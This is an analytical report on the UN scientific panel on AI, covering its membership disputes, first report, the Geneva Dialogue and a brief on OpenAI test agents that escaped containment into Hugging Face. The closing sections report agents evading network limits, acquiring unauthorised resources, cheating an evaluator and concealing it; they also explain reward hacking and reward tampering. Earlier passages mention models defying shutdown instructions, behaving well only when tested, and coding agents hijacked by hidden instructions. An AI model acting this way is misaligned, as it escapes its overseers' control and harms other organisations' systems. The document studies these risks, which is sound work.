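The American vote against the panel in February was unsurprising, because officials had made their hostility public soon after the August meeting. On 24 September, the day before the open call, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* identifies him as the head of the White House science and technology office. A month later, in a statement mostly about military AI, the United States (2025) described efforts to control the technology through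 the UN as "counterproductive".

It is harder to explain why the United States did not vote against it in August. A new policy is unlikely to be the reason, because the same administration was in office and had published the AI Action Plan cited in the October statement in July. The delegation may have thought a resolution with no money and no regulatory powers was not worth opposing alone, then changed its mind when the panel was about to start work. The selection of members also gave it a new complaint. But no American official has given a reason in any of these statements, and little of Lovelace's speech was about transparency.

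The United States had already objected to a scientific panel in 2024, under President Biden, calling it premature and duplicative. Lovelace instead objected on grounds of sovereignty and strategic competition, which would apply equally to a panel whose science was excellent.

The panel can only assess research, so her claim that the UN was trying to regulate AI is closer to what some of the panel's supporters hope for than to what the panel does. Spain's delegate spoke of governance frameworks minutes after the vote, and Guterres had said when he presented the list that the world needed shared understandings "to build effective guardrails". A government that opposes international rules on AI has some reason to oppose the evidence-gathering meant to precede them, though it could also have decided that it was better to have a say in that evidence.

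The panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired professor of linguistics and computer science at the University of Colorado. Their government's vote does not affect their seats.

### Who the members are

The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, as IISD notes, and the others have one each. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, so it meets the requirement of gender balance. Women hold five of the eight African seats but only three of the ten Asia-Pacific seats.

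Geographical balance is more debatable. All five UN regional groups have members on the panel, but the resolution doesn't define a balanced distribution. The table sorts the nationalities in the United Nations' *Panel Members* by regional group, and compares each group's total with the number of seats it would have if seats were proportional to its number of countries. It counts Türkiye and the United States with the Western group, as the UN does in elections.

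| Regional group | Member states | Panel members | Seats in proportion to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 6 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional share of members. Equal shares, which the zero draft of 2025 had proposed for its elected committee, would have given each group eight. Latin America and Eastern Europe fare worst on either measure. The UN could answer that it also had to look for outstanding expertise, and that much AI research is done in Western countries. Compared with the International AI Safety Report, the panel still includes members from several countries that rarely take part in such work, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

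Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Four of the eight African members hold professorships in Europe or North America: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. Bissyandé also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Besides Kumar and Palmer, six members have posts at American universities. One of them, Hoda Heidari, the member from Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon.

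Where members work matters for the instruction to include countries at different levels of technological development. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know well what researchers in Dakar lack, but she has reliable computing power for her own work. Other members have daily experience of such conditions. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for African languages.

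The list satisfies the firm limits on membership. Three countries have the maximum of two nationals, and two universities, ETH Zürich and Princeton, have the maximum of two affiliates. El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany both teach at ETH Zürich. Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence* names Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova, who is Latvian. None of the profiles mentions a job in the UN system.

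The panel is weakest on the "interdisciplinary perspective" that the resolution requires. Going by the profiles, about three quarters of the members are computer scientists or AI engineers. The rest include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher; Sonia Livingstone, a scholar of children's rights online; Bilal Mateen, a doctor; Maria Ressa, a journalist; and two physicists. The only economist is Leslie Teo, a former chief economist at Singapore's sovereign wealth fund who now leads development of a language model for Southeast Asia. No profile describes a specialist in labour markets or a political scientist, although the mandate covers AI's effects on jobs and elections.

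Counting job titles exaggerates the gap, because several of the computer scientists study social questions. Korolova has a joint post in public affairs, and Heidari works in a department of societal computing. They can judge whether a hiring algorithm treats applicants fairly, but assessing a claim that AI has lowered wages across an economy requires other methods. The panel will have to get expertise in those methods from outsiders, whom it may consult only informally.

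### Was the selection open enough?

Lovelace's complaint about transparency deserves the most attention of the American objections, and it does not depend on her view of the UN. Civil-society groups with quite different politics had predicted the problem in June 2025, when the co-facilitators dropped the appointment committee.

The UN published its criteria, the fields it was looking for, the number of applicants and the names of the reviewing organisations. This information shows that the competition was open to anyone, but it doesn't let an outsider check why the 40 members were chosen. Mexico praised the diligence of the process but gave no details, at least in the UN's summary. The Group of 77 repeated that the selection should be transparent, inclusive and merit-based, but credited Guterres only with ensuring broad geographical representation.

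Scientists may not apply if their rejection would be made public, and candid assessments of named people are hard to write for publication. But the UN could still have released the size of the shortlist, a breakdown of applicants by region and field, and the names of the successful candidates whom governments had nominated. Those names would have been particularly useful, because governments disputed the nomination provision until the final draft, and outsiders cannot tell how much nomination affected the selection.

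### Members from technology companies

Oweke counts four members as working mainly for large American technology companies. Going by their profiles, these are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese, who is chief scientist of Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence with these members on it, and notes that some of the companies are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

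Their jobs differ a good deal. Tadesse leads a laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and charities, and CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* describes the laboratory's subjects as sustainability, humanitarian work and health. Nickel studies how to align advanced AI with human aims and govern it democratically. Barral and Savarese hold senior research positions at companies that sell AI, so a critical finding about their employers' products would be more awkward for them.

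Members other than these four also have commercial interests. Román Orús of Spain co-founded Multiverse Computing, a quantum and AI company, and is its chief scientific officer. Marivate, Piotr Sankowski of Poland and Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates have each helped found AI businesses. Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba's cloud division before moving to a research laboratory. No member is listed as holding a post at OpenAI or Anthropic, but Ahmed later reported that the panel had close ties to people who had funded both companies, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

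The business groups that had wanted company scientists on the panel had a point, because much of the work on the newest models happens inside companies, and an engineer who has trained one can spot an implausible claim that an academic might accept. But the panel could get this knowledge without making company scientists members. Morse and colleagues, who wanted no experts with direct industry ties on the panel, proposed a separate industry council to advise it and suggested letting up to three specialists with industry ties join each working group. Companies could then have contributed their knowledge without helping to decide the panel's conclusions.

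The UN chose to rely on disclosure and on the members' promise to act independently. The four company employees among the 40 members cannot outvote the rest, but they could still shape a chapter in their own field, where few colleagues know enough to contradict them. Rules on recusal would therefore matter more than the number of company employees.

### Members with links to governments

Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov concerned a different employer, Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned. According to his United Nations profile, he is its managing director for "Human-Centric AI". He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. In the UN's summary, the Ukrainian delegate describes him as "managing" the bank, which overstates his role there, since his title suggests that he runs one area of its work. The summary contains no Russian reply.

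Government ties are common on the panel. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A ban on such ties would have excluded them too, along with many of the people who know how states use AI. Ukraine's case is easier to defend as an objection to one state, which was waging war against it, than as a general rule about who can be independent.

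Lovelace's fear of authoritarian influence is also hard to reconcile with the membership list. China has two members, Russia has one, and the Iranian member works in Pittsburgh, while 15 of the 40 come from the Western group. No government has enough nationals on the panel to control it through them. A government that wanted to influence the panel would do better to pressure individual members, and those who live under a repressive government are the most exposed to such pressure.

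Friendlier governments also struggle to see the members as private individuals. Four days after the vote, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) welcomed Alhanai's appointment and called her one of two "representatives from the Arab region", although under the resolution she represents only herself.

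## The first report and the first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, less than three weeks after the appointment vote. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Ressa is a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate who has spent years investigating online disinformation. The panel had to produce a report by the time the Dialogue opened on 6 July, and it published a preliminary one on 1 July.

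### Four months of work

The members first formed seven working groups, which covered AI science; uses in science, health, education and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and management and governance. Bengio said at the General Assembly briefing on 19 June, which UN Transcripts recorded, that members had ranked the groups by how much they could contribute to each. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the group on schedule and circulated drafts but had no extra say over the content. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met once a week.

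The panel's members met in Madrid for three days in April. They settled the report's structure and scope and set up a small editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. They also agreed on a final sign-off process in which any member could record a dissent. In all, the panel held more than 60 online meetings.

The panel's members wrote most of the report after Madrid. At the launch, Ressa said they had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May, according to UN Transcripts. The report is 58 pages long and has 386 references. The panel offers the full text in English and French, but only the executive summary in the UN's four other official languages.

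### What "broad consensus" means

In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the report as a "broad consensus" and says no member has to endorse every point. It calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

Ressa made a stronger claim at the launch, calling the findings the minimum on which everyone agreed and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio had been more careful in June, when he said that members sometimes kept to what a sufficient majority accepted. His account fits the disclaimer better. Most members support any given sentence in the report, and nobody objected to it strongly enough to have a dissent printed.

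Ressa's image of a floor also leaves out that a search for consensus can remove contested reassuring claims as well as the most alarming ones. The report may therefore overstate some dangers and understate others.

### Staff, donors and outside review

Amandeep Gill leads the panel's secretariat, and eight of his staff from the UN digital office work on coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN, including ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text. They answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters.

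The report does not identify the passages these three drafted. In June the United Kingdom asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting. Ressa had already told the Assembly that support staff had "clear and limited roles", and neither co-chair added detail. The question is reasonable because the panel speaks well of some UN projects. For example, it suggests that the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres proposed, may help poorer countries pay for computing power and training. Nothing shows that UN staff suggested this, but a short account of who drafted what would let readers judge.

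The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's creator. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them, so the "existing resources" that the Assembly offered in 2025 were evidently not enough. Four of the panel's members are nationals of the three donor countries. In June, Bengio asked governments to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid.

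The panel does not describe any review by outside experts. It calls the report a baseline for wider consultation later. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult experts and other interested groups.

The report contains several mistakes that a careful outside reader would probably have caught. In the body, the panel writes that automated laboratories have produced data more than ten times as fast in the search for new materials, but in the executive summary it reports a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery, which is a much bigger claim. The panel also writes that Mozilla, with the help of AI, raised its monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser by 1,000 percent, from between 20 and 30 to 423, but that is a rise of at least 1,300 percent. The summary also gives the wrong year for the finding that about 60 percent of Americans in 2018 worked in jobs that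 did not exist in 1940, and it leaves out that the finding is about the United States. None of these mistakes overturns a conclusion, but many officials will read only the summary.

Bengio said the report was called preliminary because the members knew from the start that they did not have time to produce an exhaustive one by July.

### Capabilities

The panel starts with capabilities, although its mandate no longer lists them. This is reasonable, since AI's benefits and dangers both depend on what it can do.

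The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI models, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score excluding the hardest tier of problems rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Several AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, much earlier than many experts had predicted.

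Another measure comes from Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They time human experts on software tasks and find the length of task that a model can complete on its own. According to the panel, this length has doubled every four to seven months. The panel does not mention that METR's headline figure is the length at which a model succeeds only half the time, so the measure is weak evidence of reliability.

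These figures are out of date because developers have released several stronger models since May. The panel expected that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Opportunities

The panel's best evidence of benefits comes from systems built for one task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. In India, an AI system has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The panel cites a 2025 study of this programme by Brant and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. It stresses that patients benefited because an existing care network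 gave them follow-up treatment.

The panel argues throughout the report that access to AI brings few gains without trained staff, reliable data and institutions that can act on the results. For example, a tool that detects disease is of little use to a patient who cannot reach a clinic.

Its most instructive example is an experiment in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues, who studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students learning mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the exercises than students without AI, and those whose chatbot gave hints and led them through the steps did 127 percent better. On a later test without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one, while those who had used the tutoring version largely avoided this harm. The experiment shows why results during practice can mislead,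 and schools buying software can look for the kind of guidance the tutoring version gave.

India had asked the panel in June to give opportunities as much attention as risks. The report does not quite do that, since only one of its seven domain chapters, the one on science, health, education and agriculture, is mainly about benefits.

### Risks

In its gravest warning, which concerns control, the panel writes that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so a developer may conclude that a model is safe when it has only behaved well during the test.

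The evidence in this part of the report is uneven. For the claim that models have lied and cheated to avoid shutdown, the panel cites a 2024 survey of examples by Park and colleagues, which is old for this field. Laboratory tests show what a system can do under conditions researchers chose, and the panel does not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The evidence on cybersecurity is more concrete. The panel devotes a two-page box to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It reports that an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best models succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent a year earlier. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before criminals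 exploit them. But AI agents are also easy to attack. In one study, attackers tricked coding agents into running harmful commands in up to 84 percent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents and code that the agents read.

The panel is more cautious about biological weapons. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a dangerous biological agent, but does not claim to know how much this raises the chance of a deliberate pandemic.

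### Impacts

The panel compares two studies of AI's effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. The panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions.

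That may be true, but the two studies do not establish it. The American result covers only one narrow age group, and a fall in hiring among the youngest workers could fail to show up in an average across all ages. Researchers would need to compare the same age group in both countries to separate the effect of institutions from the effect of age.

The figures on concentration are firmer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The panel concludes that most governments depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

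Harm to children is already widespread. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse.

Language is another source of inequality. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test AI models on a small fraction of them. The panel gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Such errors give hospitals a strong reason to test a system in the local language before using it, however well it performs in English.

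In the chapter on human rights and democracy, the panel advises that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems are designed. This is hard to reconcile with its mandate to be non-prescriptive. The panel could have stayed neutral by comparing the evidence for the two approaches.

### The evidence dilemma and the gaps

Policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may come too late. The panel calls this the evidence dilemma, an idea it takes from the International AI Safety Report. Bengio told the Assembly that studies take months or years to conduct and publish, while companies release new systems without waiting. A government can therefore spend money guarding against a danger that never arrives, or ignore a real one for lack of proof. Bengio proposed considering the stakes and worrying more about weak evidence of a catastrophe than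 about weak evidence of a manageable harm.

This is ordinary risk management, but it requires some idea of how likely each outcome is. The IPCC attaches fixed terms such as "high confidence" to its findings. The UN panel's July report has no such scale, so a minister cannot easily tell which warnings rest on many studies and which on a few laboratory tests.

The panel does list seven areas in which it cannot draw confident conclusions:

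- whether faster work on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies
- what AI will do to employment, especially for people starting their careers
- how far AI helps criminals or terrorists to use biological and chemical technologies
- how much energy, water and minerals AI consumes over its whole life cycle
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware
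- whether the existing rules and standards for AI work
- how AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on societies

The economic forecasts that the panel cites vary especially widely, from a productivity gain of under 1 percent in ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply falling wages. The panel also admits that most economic studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Policy based on those studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

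### What governments asked for in June

Most speakers at the June briefing praised the panel, then raised their own priorities. Developing countries concentrated on access to AI. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked what the panel would recommend on financing, technology transfer and intellectual property barriers. The report offers some options for poorer countries, such as joint doctoral programmes and free computing credits for local developers, but has little on technology transfer.

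Several governments asked about the panel's independence. Pakistan wanted safeguards against the influence of large technology companies, and France urged the members to stay detached from "considerations of power and money" and not to be afraid to raise the alarm. Russia asked how people could keep control of AI systems that help build their successors. Bengio replied that leading AI companies plan to build such systems, and that scientists do not yet know how to make sure the systems follow instructions.

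Nepal and the United Arab Emirates wanted the panel to study AI's energy use, and the panel named the environment as a likely subject for a thematic brief. The Emirates also asked about people with disabilities. The panel mentions assistive technology in the report's executive summary but does not give the subject its own section.

The United Kingdom asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report. Ressa replied at the end that the panel had relied on that report's synthesis and cited it. This spares the panel from repeating the work, but governments should not count the two as independent assessments where they agree on the dangers of advanced models, especially as they share a chair.

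South Korea asked to see the report before the Dialogue so that delegations could prepare. They had it five days before the opening.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

Accounts differ on how many people came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend. By either count, far more governments took part than in most earlier meetings on AI.

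The panel had one hour of the two-day Dialogue for its presentation. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists it straight after the opening ceremony and before three hours of speeches by governments and others. Delegations split up in the afternoon to discuss separate themes. El Salvador, one of the Dialogue's two chairs, had said in June that it was looking for ways to include the panel's members in those discussions too.

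In his opening speech, Guterres called for a global system of governance and wider access to AI, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The President of the Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, spoke about sexual deepfakes, saying that 99 percent of deepfake content was reportedly sexually suggestive and that 96 percent targeted women and girls. The panel's report, published five days earlier, gives the share of deepfake videos targeting women and girls as 99 percent. Both figures support the same point, but they differ, even though the Assembly created the panel to give governments common figures.

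Human rights are one of the panel's main subjects, and governments divided over them. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compared the written statements. The statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and those of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. The post concluded that access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments. A scientific report was unlikely to resolve the division over human rights, because the governments were not disagreeing about the evidence.

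The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They reported four areas where views were beginning to converge, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build up countries' own capacity. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. CADE also lists human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the recurring themes.

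The emphasis on capacity closely matches the panel's finding that the AI divide concerns influence over the technology as well as access to it. This does not prove that the report persuaded anyone. Developing countries had asked for help with capacity since the 2025 negotiations and would have done so again without the report, though the panel did give them figures they could cite.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that universal participation gives the Dialogue a legitimacy that smaller forums lack, but also means it tends to settle on what nobody opposes. The difficulty for the new co-chairs will be turning this general agreement into common understandings at the next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

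### The United States

The United States had said nothing at the June briefing. Neither Xinhua nor CADE mentions an American contribution in Geneva, but their accounts are short and may have omitted one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) includes the Dialogue among that summer's meetings, at which the two leading AI powers moved further apart.

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter said that the US government had withdrawn two advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, and reinstated them only the night before. He asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio repeated that the panel does not make recommendations. Ressa said that this made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and that it was up to governments to make decisions in Geneva. But the Dialogue cannot make rules,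 and the US government, which has the most control over the leading developers, was already acting alone.

### Does the report hide human responsibility?

The sharpest criticism of the report's content concerns its definition of AI. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to generate outputs. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this definition leaves out the people who build these systems. He argues that governments will use the report as a reference and may carry the omission into their policies.

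He supports this by comparing the panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed" to operate with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped "designed" and replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU's AI Act of 2024 used "designed" again. The panel's definition doesn't refer to design or objectives.

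The comparison is accurate, and the older wording was better in one respect, because it reminded readers that somebody chooses what a system is for. Salvaggio is less convincing when he treats the phrase "learn from experience" as an ideological step towards seeing machines as people, since computer scientists have defined machine learning in those terms for decades. He also sees Bengio's concern with catastrophic risk in the definition, but the wording may owe as much to Schölkopf, who is also a panel member, because the panel's explanation of language models draws on an article by Bottou and Schölkopf.

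Several passages in the report count against the claim that it erases responsibility. Salvaggio himself quotes one, in which the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, but he treats it as an exception. Elsewhere, the panel writes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and calls for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems.

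Some sentences do support him. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations. Chatbots did not decide to do this; companies trained them on the preferences of users, who tend to like being agreed with, and some companies profit when conversations last longer. A regulator who read only that sentence might look for a fault in the software and miss the companies' financial incentive.

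Salvaggio also observes that the panel takes its examples of harm mostly from language models and its examples of benefit from other kinds of AI. This is largely right, although the tutoring experiment in Türkiye is an exception. The panel does say that task-specific systems have produced the clearest gains, but a reader could still easily take AlphaFold's success as evidence that chatbots are useful.

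His criticism therefore applies to the definition and some careless phrasing, but not to the report as a whole. The panel could address most of it in 2027 by restoring a few words from the OECD's 2019 definition.

### Was this an annual report?

The Dialogue's programme is further evidence that the July text counts as the annual report for 2026, even though Bengio reserves that title for the 2027 edition. The organisers listed the text the panel presented as "the annual report", and no government complained when Bengio told them in June to expect a preliminary assessment. The panel therefore met its reporting duty for the year.

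Calling the first report preliminary raises the standard for the next one. The panel has ten months between the two Dialogues, though it spent part of that time on its September thematic brief. It can no longer blame a late start if the report it takes to New York in May 2027 again lacks outside review, a published method or a clear statement of how certain each finding is.

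## The early-warning role and the first thematic brief, September 2026

UN officials call the panel an early-warning system, but governments did not give it that task. Negotiators removed early warning from the Compact after its first draft in 2024, and from the panel's terms of reference after the elements paper of February 2025. Guterres revived the idea in a speech a month after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without it. The panel's first real test in the role came a year later, on 21 September 2026, when it published a thematic brief about AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI into another company's systems.

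### How the phrase came back

On the day of adoption, 26 August 2025, Guterres's spokesman kept close to what governments had agreed. He said in the UN's *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* that the panel would help countries "anticipate emerging challenges", a phrase Spain's foreign ministry also used that day. On 24 September, Guterres told the Security Council that the panel and the Dialogue would connect "science, policy and practice" (UN News, 2025).

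A day later, at the launch of the Dialogue, Guterres called the panel "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine" (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). This appears to be his first use of the phrase for the panel. He announced the open call for candidates in the same speech, so scientists were applying to a body he had already described this way.

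The UN then used the phrase in its FAQ on the panel, writing that the panel "acts as an early-warning system and evidence engine" and crediting the idea to the Secretary-General, not to the Assembly. The FAQ's separate entry on the panel's mandate does not mention early warning.

Other UN offices describe the early-warning role in their own ways. UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, expects the panel to warn of threats such as disinformation (*The artificial intelligence we want*). Governments already know about that threat. By July 2026, Guterres was describing the panel's role more modestly. At the launch of its first report, he said he was looking to its members for "an authoritative reference point" (UN, 2026).

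Only the General Assembly can assign tasks to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, however the Secretary-General describes it. The only basis for an early-warning role in resolution 79/325 is the panel's power to issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". In its July report, the panel said it would use briefs for "developments as they arise". It may therefore warn governments whenever it chooses, but it isn't required to issue warnings between annual reports.

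### What a working system would need

The AI panel has very little of what a tsunami warning centre has. A tsunami centre gets constant readings from instruments at sea, has criteria for issuing an alert, can issue one within minutes, and sends it to national agencies whose job is to act on it.

The biggest gap is in incident data. No company or government has to tell the panel when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, but it draws on news stories and so misses incidents that companies keep private. The panel acknowledges in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

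The panel also has no set threshold for publishing a brief. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the breach at Hugging Face with a list of indicators of loss of control and finds at least two of them. The agent acquired resources it had no authority to use, and it pursued a goal from its training in a situation where the goal no longer fitted. The panel could commit to publishing a brief whenever indicators like these appear outside a test environment. It would lose some freedom, but critics would find it harder to claim that the members pick cases to suit their own views.

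The panel is better placed to work quickly because no government has to approve a brief. The main limit is the time its unpaid members can spare.

Nobody has to respond to a warning from the panel. The annual report has a guaranteed place at the Dialogue, but a brief does not, though the co-chairs can raise one when they update the Assembly.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in environments that it meant to keep isolated. The agents got around the network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those at Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes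 from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that accompanies the brief.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool not designed for the purpose, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

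The main dates in 2026 were:

- May to July: the agents' activity, most of it inside OpenAI
- 11 to 13 July: the attack on Hugging Face, by the OECD monitor's dating
- 16 July: Hugging Face reports the intrusion
- 21 July: OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible
- 21 September: the panel publishes its brief

The panel's brief appeared 67 days after the public first learned of the intrusion and 62 days after OpenAI's confirmation. The disclosure dates come from *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that regards loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem.

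That is very fast for a UN scientific body but slow for a warning. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) was online by 25 July, four days after OpenAI's confirmation, but it is a short, AI-generated summary of press coverage and describes a single agent. The panel used its extra two months to draw on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by the testing organisation METR.

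The panel calls METR's work "an independent investigation". METR is a separate organisation, but OpenAI engaged it, which the panel's web page does not mention. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, METR stressed that its review would be brief and limited to a specific set of questions, not a full inquiry into root causes. Because the panel can only synthesise existing research, it had to rely on what the two companies chose to disclose about anything METR did not examine.

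### What the panel concluded

Bengio summarised the main finding in the panel's press release. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue that goal, and ran in an environment that did not stop it. Bengio said all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what the system's developers or users want. The panel traces such goals to training. Developers score an AI agent's attempts at a task and adjust the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the agent can score well in a way the developers did not intend, such as finding the answers to a test instead of solving it, training reinforces the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring itself.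 Training can also teach an agent to hide its cheating, because it loses the reward only if the evaluator notices.

The panel's immediate lesson from the incident is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Its "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stronger security may not be enough to contain such agents, because a capable one can study a safeguard and plan around it.

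The panel concludes from this that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The incident alone is weak evidence for such a broad claim. If OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the breach shows more about what agents do when safeguards are poor than about how they would fare against good ones. Other cases make the concern more plausible. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached external systems during similar tests. But these cases could also mean that both companies were careless.

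Bengio's contrast with the laboratory also needs qualifying. The agents broke into real systems, but they were in a company's training and testing programme, and their task was to find ways into computers. The incident is much stronger evidence than the contrived shutdown tests that the panel cited in July, but it does not show how often agents in everyday use behave this way.

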